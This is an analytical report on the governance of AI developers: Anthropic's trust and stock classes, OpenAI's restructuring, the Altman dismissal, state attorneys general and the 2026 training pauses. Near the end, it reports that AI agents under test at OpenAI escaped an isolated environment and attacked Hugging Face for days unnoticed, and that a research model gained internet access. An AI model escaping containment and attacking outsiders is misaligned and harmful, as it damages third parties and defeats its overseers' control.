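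Anthropic has changed its stated purpose once. In its 2021 charter, it promised to develop advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", as Willison (2026) found in copies of its Delaware filings. Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

### How the trust gained its seats

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its first major funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to look for weaknesses in the design. The trust that replaced it began with the right to elect one of the company's five directors. It would gain a second seat and then a third as time passed or Anthropic raised set amounts of money, giving it a majority within four years. Anthropic wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested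 arrangement. It also thought that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that outside checks matter more as the company's effects on society grow.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can request information from Anthropic, but the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality. The company can go to court to enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for the public.

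The board later grew to seven seats, four of them for the trust. The trust's directors became a majority when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the software executive Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trust's seats in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. The vacancy left three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders, so the trust no longer had a majority, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

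Anthropic also allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong. It did not announce the percentages, so outsiders could not tell how easily investors might override the trustees. The charter that Anthropic amended in September 2026 contains no such provision, according to loops, who concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished at the time.

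At the November 2026 listing, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) described a more specific rule, under which dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. By that account, a single co-founder can block the dissolution. Zvi Mowshowitz adds on his blog, thezvi, that the founders can overrule the trust with the help of the employees, who have their own class of stock for voting on special matters.

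### Who controls Anthropic after its listing?

Anthropic now has five classes of stock, which split votes from money in different ways.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
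| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing Class T directors, with an exception for one seat | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |

The single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, enough to outvote all other shares combined, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven co-founders owns about 3.2% of the Class A stock after the listing, or roughly 22% together. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares by selling new ones to others, the founders' combined portion would fall to about 11%.

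Amodei controls this share jointly with the other six members of Founder LLC. Each has one vote, so any four can usually decide how the LLC votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Without a majority, the Class F vote generally follows the split among Class A shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

The founders' control ends some time after most of them have left. Libnanews, citing the final prospectus, reports that the process starts once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, and that Anthropic takes back the share without payment after another 450 days. The *Los Angeles Times*, writing about the October draft, put the delay at about three years. Class A shareholders would then elect the directors previously chosen by the founders, and the trust would keep its own seats. Directors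 would also begin serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile buyer's attempt to replace the board, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

Press accounts differ on the board's seventh seat. According to NPR, the trust has four directors and the founders effectively control the other three. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) reports that the trust and the other shareholders have three directors each, and that the trust nominates the seventh but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person.

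Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states on the prospectus cover that the Class T directors make up a majority of the board, which means at least four of the seven seats, and that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove them. The seventh seat is therefore one of the trust's seats, as NPR's count implies. The consent rule that Ortutay reports from the filing explains the word "generally", since the trust can fill only three of its four seats on its own.

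Ortutay expects the founders to control the nominating committee, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations but exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The trust's majority therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can block the trust's choice for the seventh seat.

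Suppose the trustees wanted to replace a chief executive who refused to delay a dangerous model. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees could not dismiss him themselves. They could replace three directors with people who would vote to dismiss him, but they would still need a fourth vote. If the seventh director disagreed, the trustees could not remove that director without the committee's consent. The founders also need the seventh director's vote to prevail over the trust, because they can elect only three directors and cannot fill the seventh seat without the trust's nomination.

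### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that pursuing its public benefit could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this reduces shareholder value in the near term. It also tells buyers of Class A stock that they cannot change the outcome of a vote or the election of a director "regardless of how they vote". The company mentions its "Company Purpose" 42 times in the 318-page document, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, and says it cannot assure investors that it will achieve this purpose.

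These warnings are weak evidence that the mission will come first. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves in court, since a shareholder who was warned can hardly claim to have been misled. The warning about opportunities also refers to "near-term" value, which is consistent with the founders' belief that safety will be profitable in the long run. Thezvi argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But the warnings make it harder for shareholders to object if Anthropic gives up revenue for its mission, as it did earlier in 2026 when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for certain military purposes.

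Investors bought a record $81.3 billion of stock in the offering, although they could not outvote the founders or choose most of the board. OpenAI's investors were also more willing to give up control than profit. They accepted a board that they did not appoint, but insisted on removing the cap on their returns.

### Founders inside ordinary companies

DeepMind began in London in 2010 as a startup funded by venture capital, and Google bought it in 2014. The sale gave it an owner that could pay for research without expecting early sales. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and its parent also forgave a debt of £1.1 billion. A laboratory that wanted to build AGI and had no product could hardly have borrowed that much on its own.

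The founders later tried to regain some independence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had negotiated with Google for years over a separate legal structure, including a form that non-profits use, because they believed that no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring, and an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI group to form Google DeepMind, which now makes the company's Gemini models.

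DeepMind's founders wanted something close to what Anthropic's founders later wrote into their charter, but they asked for it after selling the company to Google. Google owned the shares, paid DeepMind's losses and increasingly needed the technology for its own products, so it had little reason to agree. Anthropic's first major investors agreed to an early version of the trust when they invested, and anyone who disliked the idea could choose not to.

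Musk had all the bargaining power at xAI and used it differently. He founded the company in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, and CNBC reported in 2025 that state records showed it had given up the status by May 2024. Musk had first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission little more than two months earlier. Investors probably did not demand the change, even though xAI announced that same month that it had raised $6 billion, because benefit status restricts a company little and Anthropic has raised far more with it. Dropping the status did spare xAI an annual report on its social and environmental performance. Since Musk controlled the company either way, his intentions mattered much more to the public than its legal form.

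SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also earns money from a competitor's success. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI subsidiary $120.5 billion for computing, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Reuters reported at the time that he and his co-founders had chosen an ordinary for-profit structure. They relied on their business plan to protect the company from commercial pressure: they would build one product, a safe superintelligence, and sell nothing before it was ready. They raised $1 billion in 2024 and another $2 billion in 2025 from investors who accepted this plan.

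The plan removes one source of pressure, since a company without customers cannot lose them by being careful, but it also removes the income that would let the company wait. Nothing in the company's legal form stops it from changing the plan, and investors are relying mainly on Sutskever's reputation. Theories of contract failure explain little about such a company, since nobody is buying anything from it yet.

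### Non-profit and public developers

Most founders of non-profit AI developers did not set out to match the largest companies. Paul Allen founded the Allen Institute for AI in 2014 to do research for the common good. It publishes its language models with the data and code behind them, which companies usually keep secret from competitors. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia together promised the institute $152 million to build open models for science.

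Yoshua Bengio started LawZero in 2025 with about $30 million from donors. He wants to build AI that can assess the risks of other systems without pursuing goals of its own, and he chose a non-profit to keep the work away from commercial and political pressure. Because LawZero has no customers, its non-profit status mainly reassures donors, as Glaeser and Shleifer's model would predict, and researchers who want their work used for safety.

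The Swiss universities and supercomputing center behind Apertus, which has no founder in the usual sense, wanted an open model that public bodies could inspect and that handled many languages well, including Swiss German and Romansh. Switzerland's federal institutes of technology provided 20 million Swiss francs for the wider program, and the supercomputing center gave it more than 10 million hours of processor time. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that time would be worth over $20 million.

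These sums are tiny beside the spending of the leading companies. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or almost $50 million a day. At that rate, LawZero's initial funding would have lasted about 15 hours, and the Allen Institute's grant three days. Anthropic's spending includes the cost of answering its customers' requests, so the gap in research spending alone is smaller, but still enormous.

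### Owned to fund a charity or to carry out a mission

Non-profits also own or control companies, for two different reasons. Some hold a company to fund a separate good cause. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey exists to support a school for poor children, so it could sell its shares, invest the money elsewhere and still run the school. Others hold a company because its work is the good cause. The Scott Trust owns the British newspaper *The Guardian* to protect the paper's independence, and would fail in that purpose if it sold the paper, even at an excellent price.

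An owner that relies on the company to fund its charity wants profits, much like any other shareholder, so it gives the public little protection against harmful products. But an owner with a mission for the company can accept lower profits if the company does its work better or more safely.

The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors to protect the mission, and it also funds grants with its OpenAI shares. If a safety decision cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose roughly a tenth of its wealth, over $16 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. Directors who care about those grants could oppose the decision with good intentions.

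Anthropic separates the roles of overseer and shareholder. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has votes but no claim on profits, so it loses no money if the share price falls and has no financial reason to put profit first. But it also lacks substantial funds of its own to hire experts, and depends on Anthropic for resources and information. According to Ortutay, a separate public benefit fund is to receive at least 5% of the company's stock, and the co-founders have promised to give away 80% of what they own. The fund will hold non-voting Class N shares, according to thezvi.

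The founders' pledge could work as a weak profit limit. Each co-founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion at the listing, so a founder who kept the promise would retain about $4 billion. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, founders have less reason to skimp on quality when they cannot spend the resulting profit on themselves. That effect disappears if they value gifts to their favorite causes as highly as their own spending. The pledge also does not limit the profits of other shareholders, or of founders who change their minds before it binds them.

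### Does the cost of computing select the survivors?

The developers with the most advanced models all sell shares without limiting investors' returns, or belong to companies that do. One explanation is that founders who want to compete choose this form. Another is that founders choose various forms, and those who cannot raise enough money for computing drop out.

Most surviving AI developers could be ordinary companies even if no founder changes course, because companies that limit profit may find it harder to raise money. Suppose that 100 founders start AI developers, and half accept a strict profit limit. Each developer must raise money three times to stay at the frontier, and the chance of success each time is 60% for an ordinary company and 30% for one with a limit. About 11 of the 50 ordinary companies would survive, but only about one of the 50 with a limit. Someone who looked only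 at the survivors might conclude that AI founders rarely wanted to limit profit, even though half of them accepted a limit.

EleutherAI is one real case that resembles this. A collective of volunteers, it released one of the largest openly available language models in early 2022 with donated computing. The next year it set up a non-profit institute and turned from building ever larger models to studying how they work. But most developers that faced the cost of computing survived by changing form or owner. OpenAI added a capped-profit company and later removed the cap, and DeepMind sold itself to Google. DeepSeek relied on its founder's hedge fund until 2026, when it reportedly turned to outside investors. Founders foresaw the cost and adapted, so choice and selection both played a part.

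The founders' ambitions came before both. Sutskever wanted OpenAI to build AGI, which led him to conclude in 2017 that it needed far more computers. Bengio could start LawZero as a non-profit because it did not have to compete for customers with the largest companies. The cost of computing rules out most strict limits on profit for a founder who decides to stay at the frontier, but it does not explain why the founder wants to be there.

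The cost of computing also puts pressure on some features of a company and not others. Anthropic, a PBC with a trust, and OpenAI, whose whole board is appointed by a non-profit, can evidently each raise more than $100 billion. Even the capped-profit form brought OpenAI billions of dollars over six years. Both companies have unusual structures, but OpenAI dropped and Anthropic avoided a cap on profits, the one feature that directly reduces an investor's gains from a great success. So a developer can survive at the frontier without being run purely for profit, although one that refused to offer investors large profits would struggle.

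Anthropic's accounts suggest that even a non-profit might have come further than this implies. By June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion and held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi. Customers paid for much of its spending, so it had used less than $10 billion of the money it raised. The Gates Foundation, the largest American charity until OpenAI's overtook it, spends roughly $9 billion a year. A non-profit can also sell services, and a very rich donor could have covered the remaining losses.

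Future commitments are harder to meet without investors. The *Los Angeles Times* puts Anthropic's agreements to buy computing at roughly $500 billion, and thezvi puts them at roughly $800 billion. Many last for years whether or not Anthropic uses the computers. Suppliers are more willing to sign such contracts with a company that has more than $100 billion in reserve and can sell more shares if its customers leave. A charity would need donors or a government to back it on the same scale. Governments have so far spent much less on open research models than on other sciences. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, costs its members more than a billion Swiss francs a year, many times the funding for Apertus.

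In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the $3 billion his company had raised left it closer to its larger rivals in research than total funding suggested, because they use much of their computing to serve customers. If he is right, the ability to raise money may matter less to the survival of developers that only do research than to those that also sell to hundreds of millions of people. His company had not released a model at the time, so outsiders could not check his claim.

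## Do the structures hold when mission and money conflict?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised very large sums while people other than their investors choose most of each company's board. This control matters only when pursuing the mission would cost investors, staff or suppliers money. OpenAI's board first seriously tested its power in November 2023, when OpenAI was still a capped-profit company controlled by a charity.

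### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The board of OpenAI's non-profit had the formal power to put the mission ahead of profit. It chose its own members, owed investors no duty to make money, and could dismiss the chief executive without asking Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars but had no board seat. When the board dismissed Altman, he returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him then left. Their successors came mainly from government and the technology industry, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*.

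Outsiders still do not know how much safety concerns contributed to the dismissal, so the episode is better evidence about who could overrule the board than about a choice between safety and profit.

After Altman's dismissal, large numbers of OpenAI employees threatened to resign and move to Microsoft. Many held equity in OpenAI and had had few chances to sell it. Outside investors began to pull out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. After Altman returned, employees were able to sell shares in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

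Microsoft made it easier for OpenAI's staff to carry out their threat to resign by promising all of them jobs. Suppose an employee's shares would bring $2 million if Altman returned and almost nothing if he did not. Staying under the old board would cost that employee about $2 million, and moving to Microsoft would cost no more than that. The board had no comparable offer to make. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers, and Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut it off.

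Money may not have been the employees' only reason. Some may have admired Altman or thought the board had acted rashly, and the size of their shareholdings is not enough to tell these motives apart. The Harvard chapter presents its own account as speculation.

### Why the board lost

The chapter explains Altman's return as a form of mission drift. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had described how a listed company can shed its social commitments even if its shareholders care about them. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and run it in a more profitable but more harmful way. One shareholder would gain $500 by selling, but would give up $10,000 to prevent the harm. If there is only a 1-in-10,000 chance that their decision determines the outcome, refusing to sell is worth about $1 to them, so they sell. Directors who foresee this adopt the harmful policy themselves to keep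 the bidder away.

OpenAI and Anthropic took votes away from shareholders to prevent this kind of drift, but the Harvard chapter argues that the danger comes from skilled staff and computer suppliers who are paid in shares. Startups have little cash, so they pay staff, and sometimes suppliers, partly this way. An employee on a salary alone usually wants a stable employer, but one with shares gains more from risky growth. Unlike ordinary shareholders, skilled staff and computer suppliers can also cripple the company by leaving. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders" and expects them to pull both companies towards profit.

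The chapter considers two remedies. A company could give staff extra shares for meeting safety targets, but somebody has to measure safety, and shares that arrive after three years will not deter a researcher whose work may contribute to a disaster decades later. It could also pay staff in cash raised by selling bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals. Few lenders would want such bonds, and AI developers need far more money than those lenders are likely to have.

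Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same events. They worry less about weak guardians than about directors who answer to nobody and damage both the investors and the mission, according to a summary of their paper in Governance Intelligence, *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026). They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to a largely self-appointing board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling in Israeli-controlled territories. Lawsuits followed, several American state pension funds sold their investments, and Fried and Reiter link the dispute to billions of dollars in lost market value at Unilever. The board also failed to stop the sales, because Unilever transferred the rights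 needed for them to continue.

The comparison with OpenAI is more accurate for the mission than for the investors. Several prominent safety researchers left after Altman's return, and the directors who had tried to act as a check lost their seats. Investors faced a serious risk of loss, but a few months later OpenAI was worth nearly three times as much as the previous year.

The legal scholars Moran Ofir and Ronit Levine-Schnur trace both problems to the combination of charity and company, which they call the "hybrid governance trap". In *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), they argue that the non-profit half lacks the safeguards of a traditional charity, such as a board independent of commercial interests, while the company half is shielded from the takeovers and shareholder claims that discipline an ordinary business. They add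 that directors who represent the public have legal authority but no money, staff or investors behind them.

These explanations imply different board designs. The board already had full legal authority in 2023, so giving it more would not have changed the outcome. If the Harvard chapter is right, a charity that owned its computers and paid its staff in cash could have dismissed Altman and survived. Fried and Reiter's argument implies that that charity's board would have been more dangerous, because nobody could have corrected its mistakes. Choosing between these views depends partly on whether the dismissal was a mistake, and the public knows too little about the board's reasons to judge.

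Ofir and Levine-Schnur also argue that OpenAI's founders either meant their charitable promises and broke them, or never meant them and used the charity as a facade. The founders' emails suggest another possibility. Sutskever concluded only after the founding that OpenAI needed far more computers, so the founders may have made the promises sincerely when they looked cheap to keep, then abandoned them when they became expensive.

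### What the attorneys general can enforce

Since 2023 the strongest outside check on OpenAI has come from two state attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California. Jennings, who represents the beneficiaries of Delaware's non-profits, began reviewing OpenAI's restructuring in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A year later, she and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, but attached conditions.

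In May 2025 Not For Private Gain had warned the attorneys general that voting control alone would not protect the mission. A controlling shareholder can elect and remove directors but cannot run the company. If the non-profit dismissed a PBC's directors for favoring profit, their replacements would have the same duty to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The attorneys general supervise only the non-profit's board, so their power over the company is no greater than the non-profit's.

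The October 2025 conditions close part of this gap. They require directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and they keep the Safety and Security Committee inside the Foundation. According to the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can also stop the release of a model that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend all the company's board meetings. Senior managers must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter, and Foundation directors twice a year. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee.

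On other matters, the directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Prices, access to models and contracts with armed forces can affect the public greatly, but the memorandum does not define which of these decisions count as questions of safety or security.

OpenAI narrowly met the condition on board membership in the first year. The Foundation had until late October 2026 to have a second director who did not sit on the company's board, and it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on September 9. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review by campaigners who had complained to Bonta about the overlap, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. The Foundation could replace company directors who approved a reckless project, but most of the people deciding whether to do so would be judging their own decision.

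The campaigners also list deals between OpenAI and businesses that its leaders partly own. One is a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold shares in Cerebras. The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies but does not ban such deals. Some of the campaigners' other complaints go beyond its terms. For example, they write that the Foundation must properly staff its safety committee, but the memorandum only entitles the Foundation to use the company's staff and resources when it reasonably needs them.

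The most serious known safety failure of the year happened during testing, before any release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack. The Foundation's committee could not have halted the attack while the company was unaware of it.

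Bonta opened an investigation and then issued a subpoena, which CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) describes as part of a wider inquiry. On November 16 he sued the Foundation and the company, accusing OpenAI of putting growth and speed ahead of safety. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he considers unsafe. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

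Bonta's suit relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which he could also use against an ordinary company. It also suggests that the October 2025 conditions may not keep him well informed. OpenAI had promised his office regular meetings and timely information, but he alleges that it answered his subpoenas mostly with already public material. If the court imposes penalties and the Foundation has to pay part of them, the money will come from charitable assets that Bonta is also responsible for protecting.

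### Musk's lawsuit

A donor can also try to hold a charity to its promises. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity" by turning it towards profit. He sought their removal and up to $134 billion in damages, which would have gone to the non-profit. Ofir and Levine-Schnur mention that 12 former employees also filed a court brief, warning that removing non-profit control would create pressure to "cut corners" on safety.

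On May 18, 2026, a jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, 2026). The cut-off dates for the three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022 (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). The jury answered questions only about these time limits (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026), so neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. Musk said he would appeal.

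Ofir and Levine-Schnur had expected the trial to test whether a hybrid could keep its public commitments at this scale, but it did not settle the question. The verdict shows a weakness in relying on donors to protect a mission. When an organization changes in several steps over a decade, as OpenAI did, a donor who sues early may have little harm to show, but may be too late to sue once the harm is obvious.

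### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's most public conflict between mission and money came in February 2026, when it refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for certain military purposes, at the risk of losing business well beyond its contract with the department. OpenAI negotiated with the department over safety constraints but did not visibly resist its demands.

In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg attribute the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI to structure. They argue that Anthropic exists to carry out a mission, while OpenAI, since its restructuring, works mainly as a source of income for its charitable parent. OpenAI's directors can therefore justify a military contract by saying it raises money to cure diseases. Anthropic's directors cannot make that argument, so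 they must ask whether the contract itself is compatible with safe AI.

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt concludes that Anthropic resisted because its leader was willing to risk the business. He observes that OpenAI had the most elaborate protections for its mission in the industry, while Anthropic's were thinner.

Eldar and Ørberg's evidence for the structural explanation is that stockholders did not use their power to override the trust during the dispute. They cite nothing the trustees did. Amodei and his co-founders also wrote the company's stated purpose, so their convictions could have produced both the unusual structure and the refusal. Two companies and one dispute are too few to separate the effect of the structure from that of the founders' convictions. The structure may have helped indirectly, because a chief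 executive whose investors cannot easily replace him has more freedom to turn down their money.

The refusal is some evidence against the Harvard chapter's prediction that staff and suppliers with shares would push Anthropic towards profit. Anthropic refused even though those people stood to lose if government business disappeared. But the prediction is about gradual pressure over years, which a single refusal cannot disprove. The refusal also turned out to be affordable, since investors bought a record amount of Anthropic's stock nine months later.

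Like Ben & Jerry's, Anthropic gave up sales on principle over a politically charged question. But the Ben & Jerry's board was acting against the wishes of the company's owner, while Anthropic's founders ran the business and owned a large part of it, so they had to weigh the cost to themselves.

Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic's investors were better protected than OpenAI's because a large enough majority of stockholders could remove the guardians, which they called a "kill switch". If, as NPR reported, dissolving the trust now requires the consent of all seven co-founders, investors can no longer do it alone, and the mission depends more on the founders' convictions and less on investors' patience.

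### The pauses of autumn 2026

Both companies slowed some of their work in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also announced a two-week halt to some training in August. On November 30 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

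The direct cost was probably small. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, leaving a tenth of its computing capacity idle for six weeks would waste about $210 million, a tiny fraction of its cash reserves. The real figure may be lower because smaller experiments continued. Losing ground to rivals could cost much more. Fortune reported that Anthropic's shares were about 45% above their offer price on December 4, so investors had not obviously punished the company, though the price had been volatile since the listing.

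The delay may not have given the public much extra time either. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Any larger benefit would depend on how Anthropic uses the six weeks.

Management announced these steps at both companies, and the announcements don't show whether Anthropic's trustees or the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee asked for them, approved them or merely heard about them. OpenAI's September pause also came after the attack on Hugging Face and the start of California's investigation, and an ordinary company worried about lawsuits might have done the same. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by outside pressure, but its founders believe that safety pays in the long run, so they may not have regarded six weeks as much of a sacrifice.

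### Can a structure at least slow the drift?

Goldblatt defends legal structure on narrower grounds. He accepts that it cannot prevent a company from abandoning its mission, but argues that it can make the failure visible and costly, and give outsiders a chance to respond. A comparison of OpenAI with xAI supports his argument. xAI gave up its public-benefit status about a year before the press reported it, while OpenAI had to defend its plan to two states and gave up half of it. The difference came from charity law, because xAI had no charitable assets for an official to protect.

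OpenAI's new form may provide less of this friction. Goldblatt points out that legislators designed the PBC for businesses that wanted to do some good, so the law protects directors who depart from the pursuit of profit. OpenAI started as a charity, and the same protection now covers directors who depart from its mission to make money. The attorneys general must be notified of major changes, but steady commercial pressure might never trigger that requirement. For example, OpenAI could launch every product a month too early without having to notify anyone under these rules.

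Older companies offer some evidence that non-profit control can last. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, review research on foundation-owned businesses. Most studies find that they perform about as well financially as comparable companies, often with less risk and more stability. The evidence on their social effects is scarcer but fairly favorable. This weakens Ofir and Levine-Schnur's claim that combining non-profit and for-profit forms is inherently unworkable. But a foundation-owned brewer such as Carlsberg does not have to raise tens of billions of dollars from outsiders, and its staff cannot earn millions by moving to a rival.

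The Harvard chapter adds that these businesses do best when the foundation's directors see themselves as owners and keep some distance from management. OpenAI's overlapping boards leave little distance. Anthropic's trustees are more separate, but their one-year terms may be too short for them to feel like owners.

Even a structure that restrains one company may not make the public much safer if competitors take the risks that company refuses. McDonnell and Rozenshtein therefore suggest that governments reward companies whose governance restrains them, through lighter regulation or preference in public contracts, and perhaps appoint one or a few of their directors. They also warn that an impressive structure could lead regulators to do less than they should. The Pentagon dispute raises a further difficulty for their proposal, because in that case the government was the customer pressing a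 company to accept fewer limits.

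## Can outsiders judge an AI product?

Who sits on a developer's board matters less to customers who can see the product getting worse and switch to a competitor. Some declines are easier to see than others. A seller needs a higher price premium to stay honest when customers are less likely to detect cheating. The same developer may therefore have strong reasons to keep its service fast and weak reasons to keep its promises about data, because customers notice slow service more easily than misused data.

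| Quality | What detection depends on | A business that runs its own tests | A member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and fluency | Using the product | Notices at once | Notices at once |
| Code that runs | Running the code, and someone watching the work | Usually notices within weeks | Notices crashes, but may miss rare errors |
| Factual reliability | Another source for the right answer | Can check a sample against known answers | Notices errors only on familiar subjects |
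| Data handling | Leaks, insiders and inspection of records | May negotiate a right to inspect | Relies on the developer's word |
| Effects on users over months | Studies with a comparison group | Could study its staff, but rarely has reason to | Cannot compare life with and without the product |
| Dangerous behavior | Rare incidents and deliberate searching | Finds common faults and misses rare ones | Usually learns from the news |

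### Faults that show up in use

In the spring of 2026, users of Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, noticed that it had got worse before the company could confirm it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three mistakes. The company lowered the tool's default amount of reasoning to make it faster (for 34 days), introduced a bug that kept erasing the tool's earlier reasoning (15 days), and added an instruction to write shorter answers, which hurt the code (4 days). Anthropic could not at first tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Users had also reported worse answers in August 2025, which Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced to three infrastructure bugs.

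Working programmers therefore notice a fall in coding quality within weeks, even when the AI developer does not, partly because they watch the tool work. InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who warned that quality drops in unwatched automated pipelines are "silent until 3 tasks downstream". Other users complained that Claude Code passed work to a cheaper model more often than they expected, which they could see only in detailed logs.

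A business with technical staff can even check which model it is getting. Some buyers reach a model through a reseller, who could save money by substituting a cheaper one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study in which about 45.8% of the unofficial services tested failed an identity check. The paper's own method is to ask a service for random numbers or strings. Each model's answers have distinctive patterns, which can be used to identify it.

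The more queries the buyer sends, the rarer the substitution it can detect. Suppose that 1% of the genuine model's answers look odd, and 20% of the substitute's do. If the reseller substitutes on 30% of requests, 6.7% of answers will look odd, which would probably show up within 100 queries. If it substitutes on 3% of requests, only about 1.6% will, and the buyer would need a few thousand queries. A reseller could also train the cheap model to imitate the fingerprint. Few private subscribers would run such a test, though they would benefit if somebody else ran it and published the result.

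### Facts and private data

A model's wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess when answering questions on subjects such as law, health and business. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of a model's failures to answer correctly in which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, but 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum setting.

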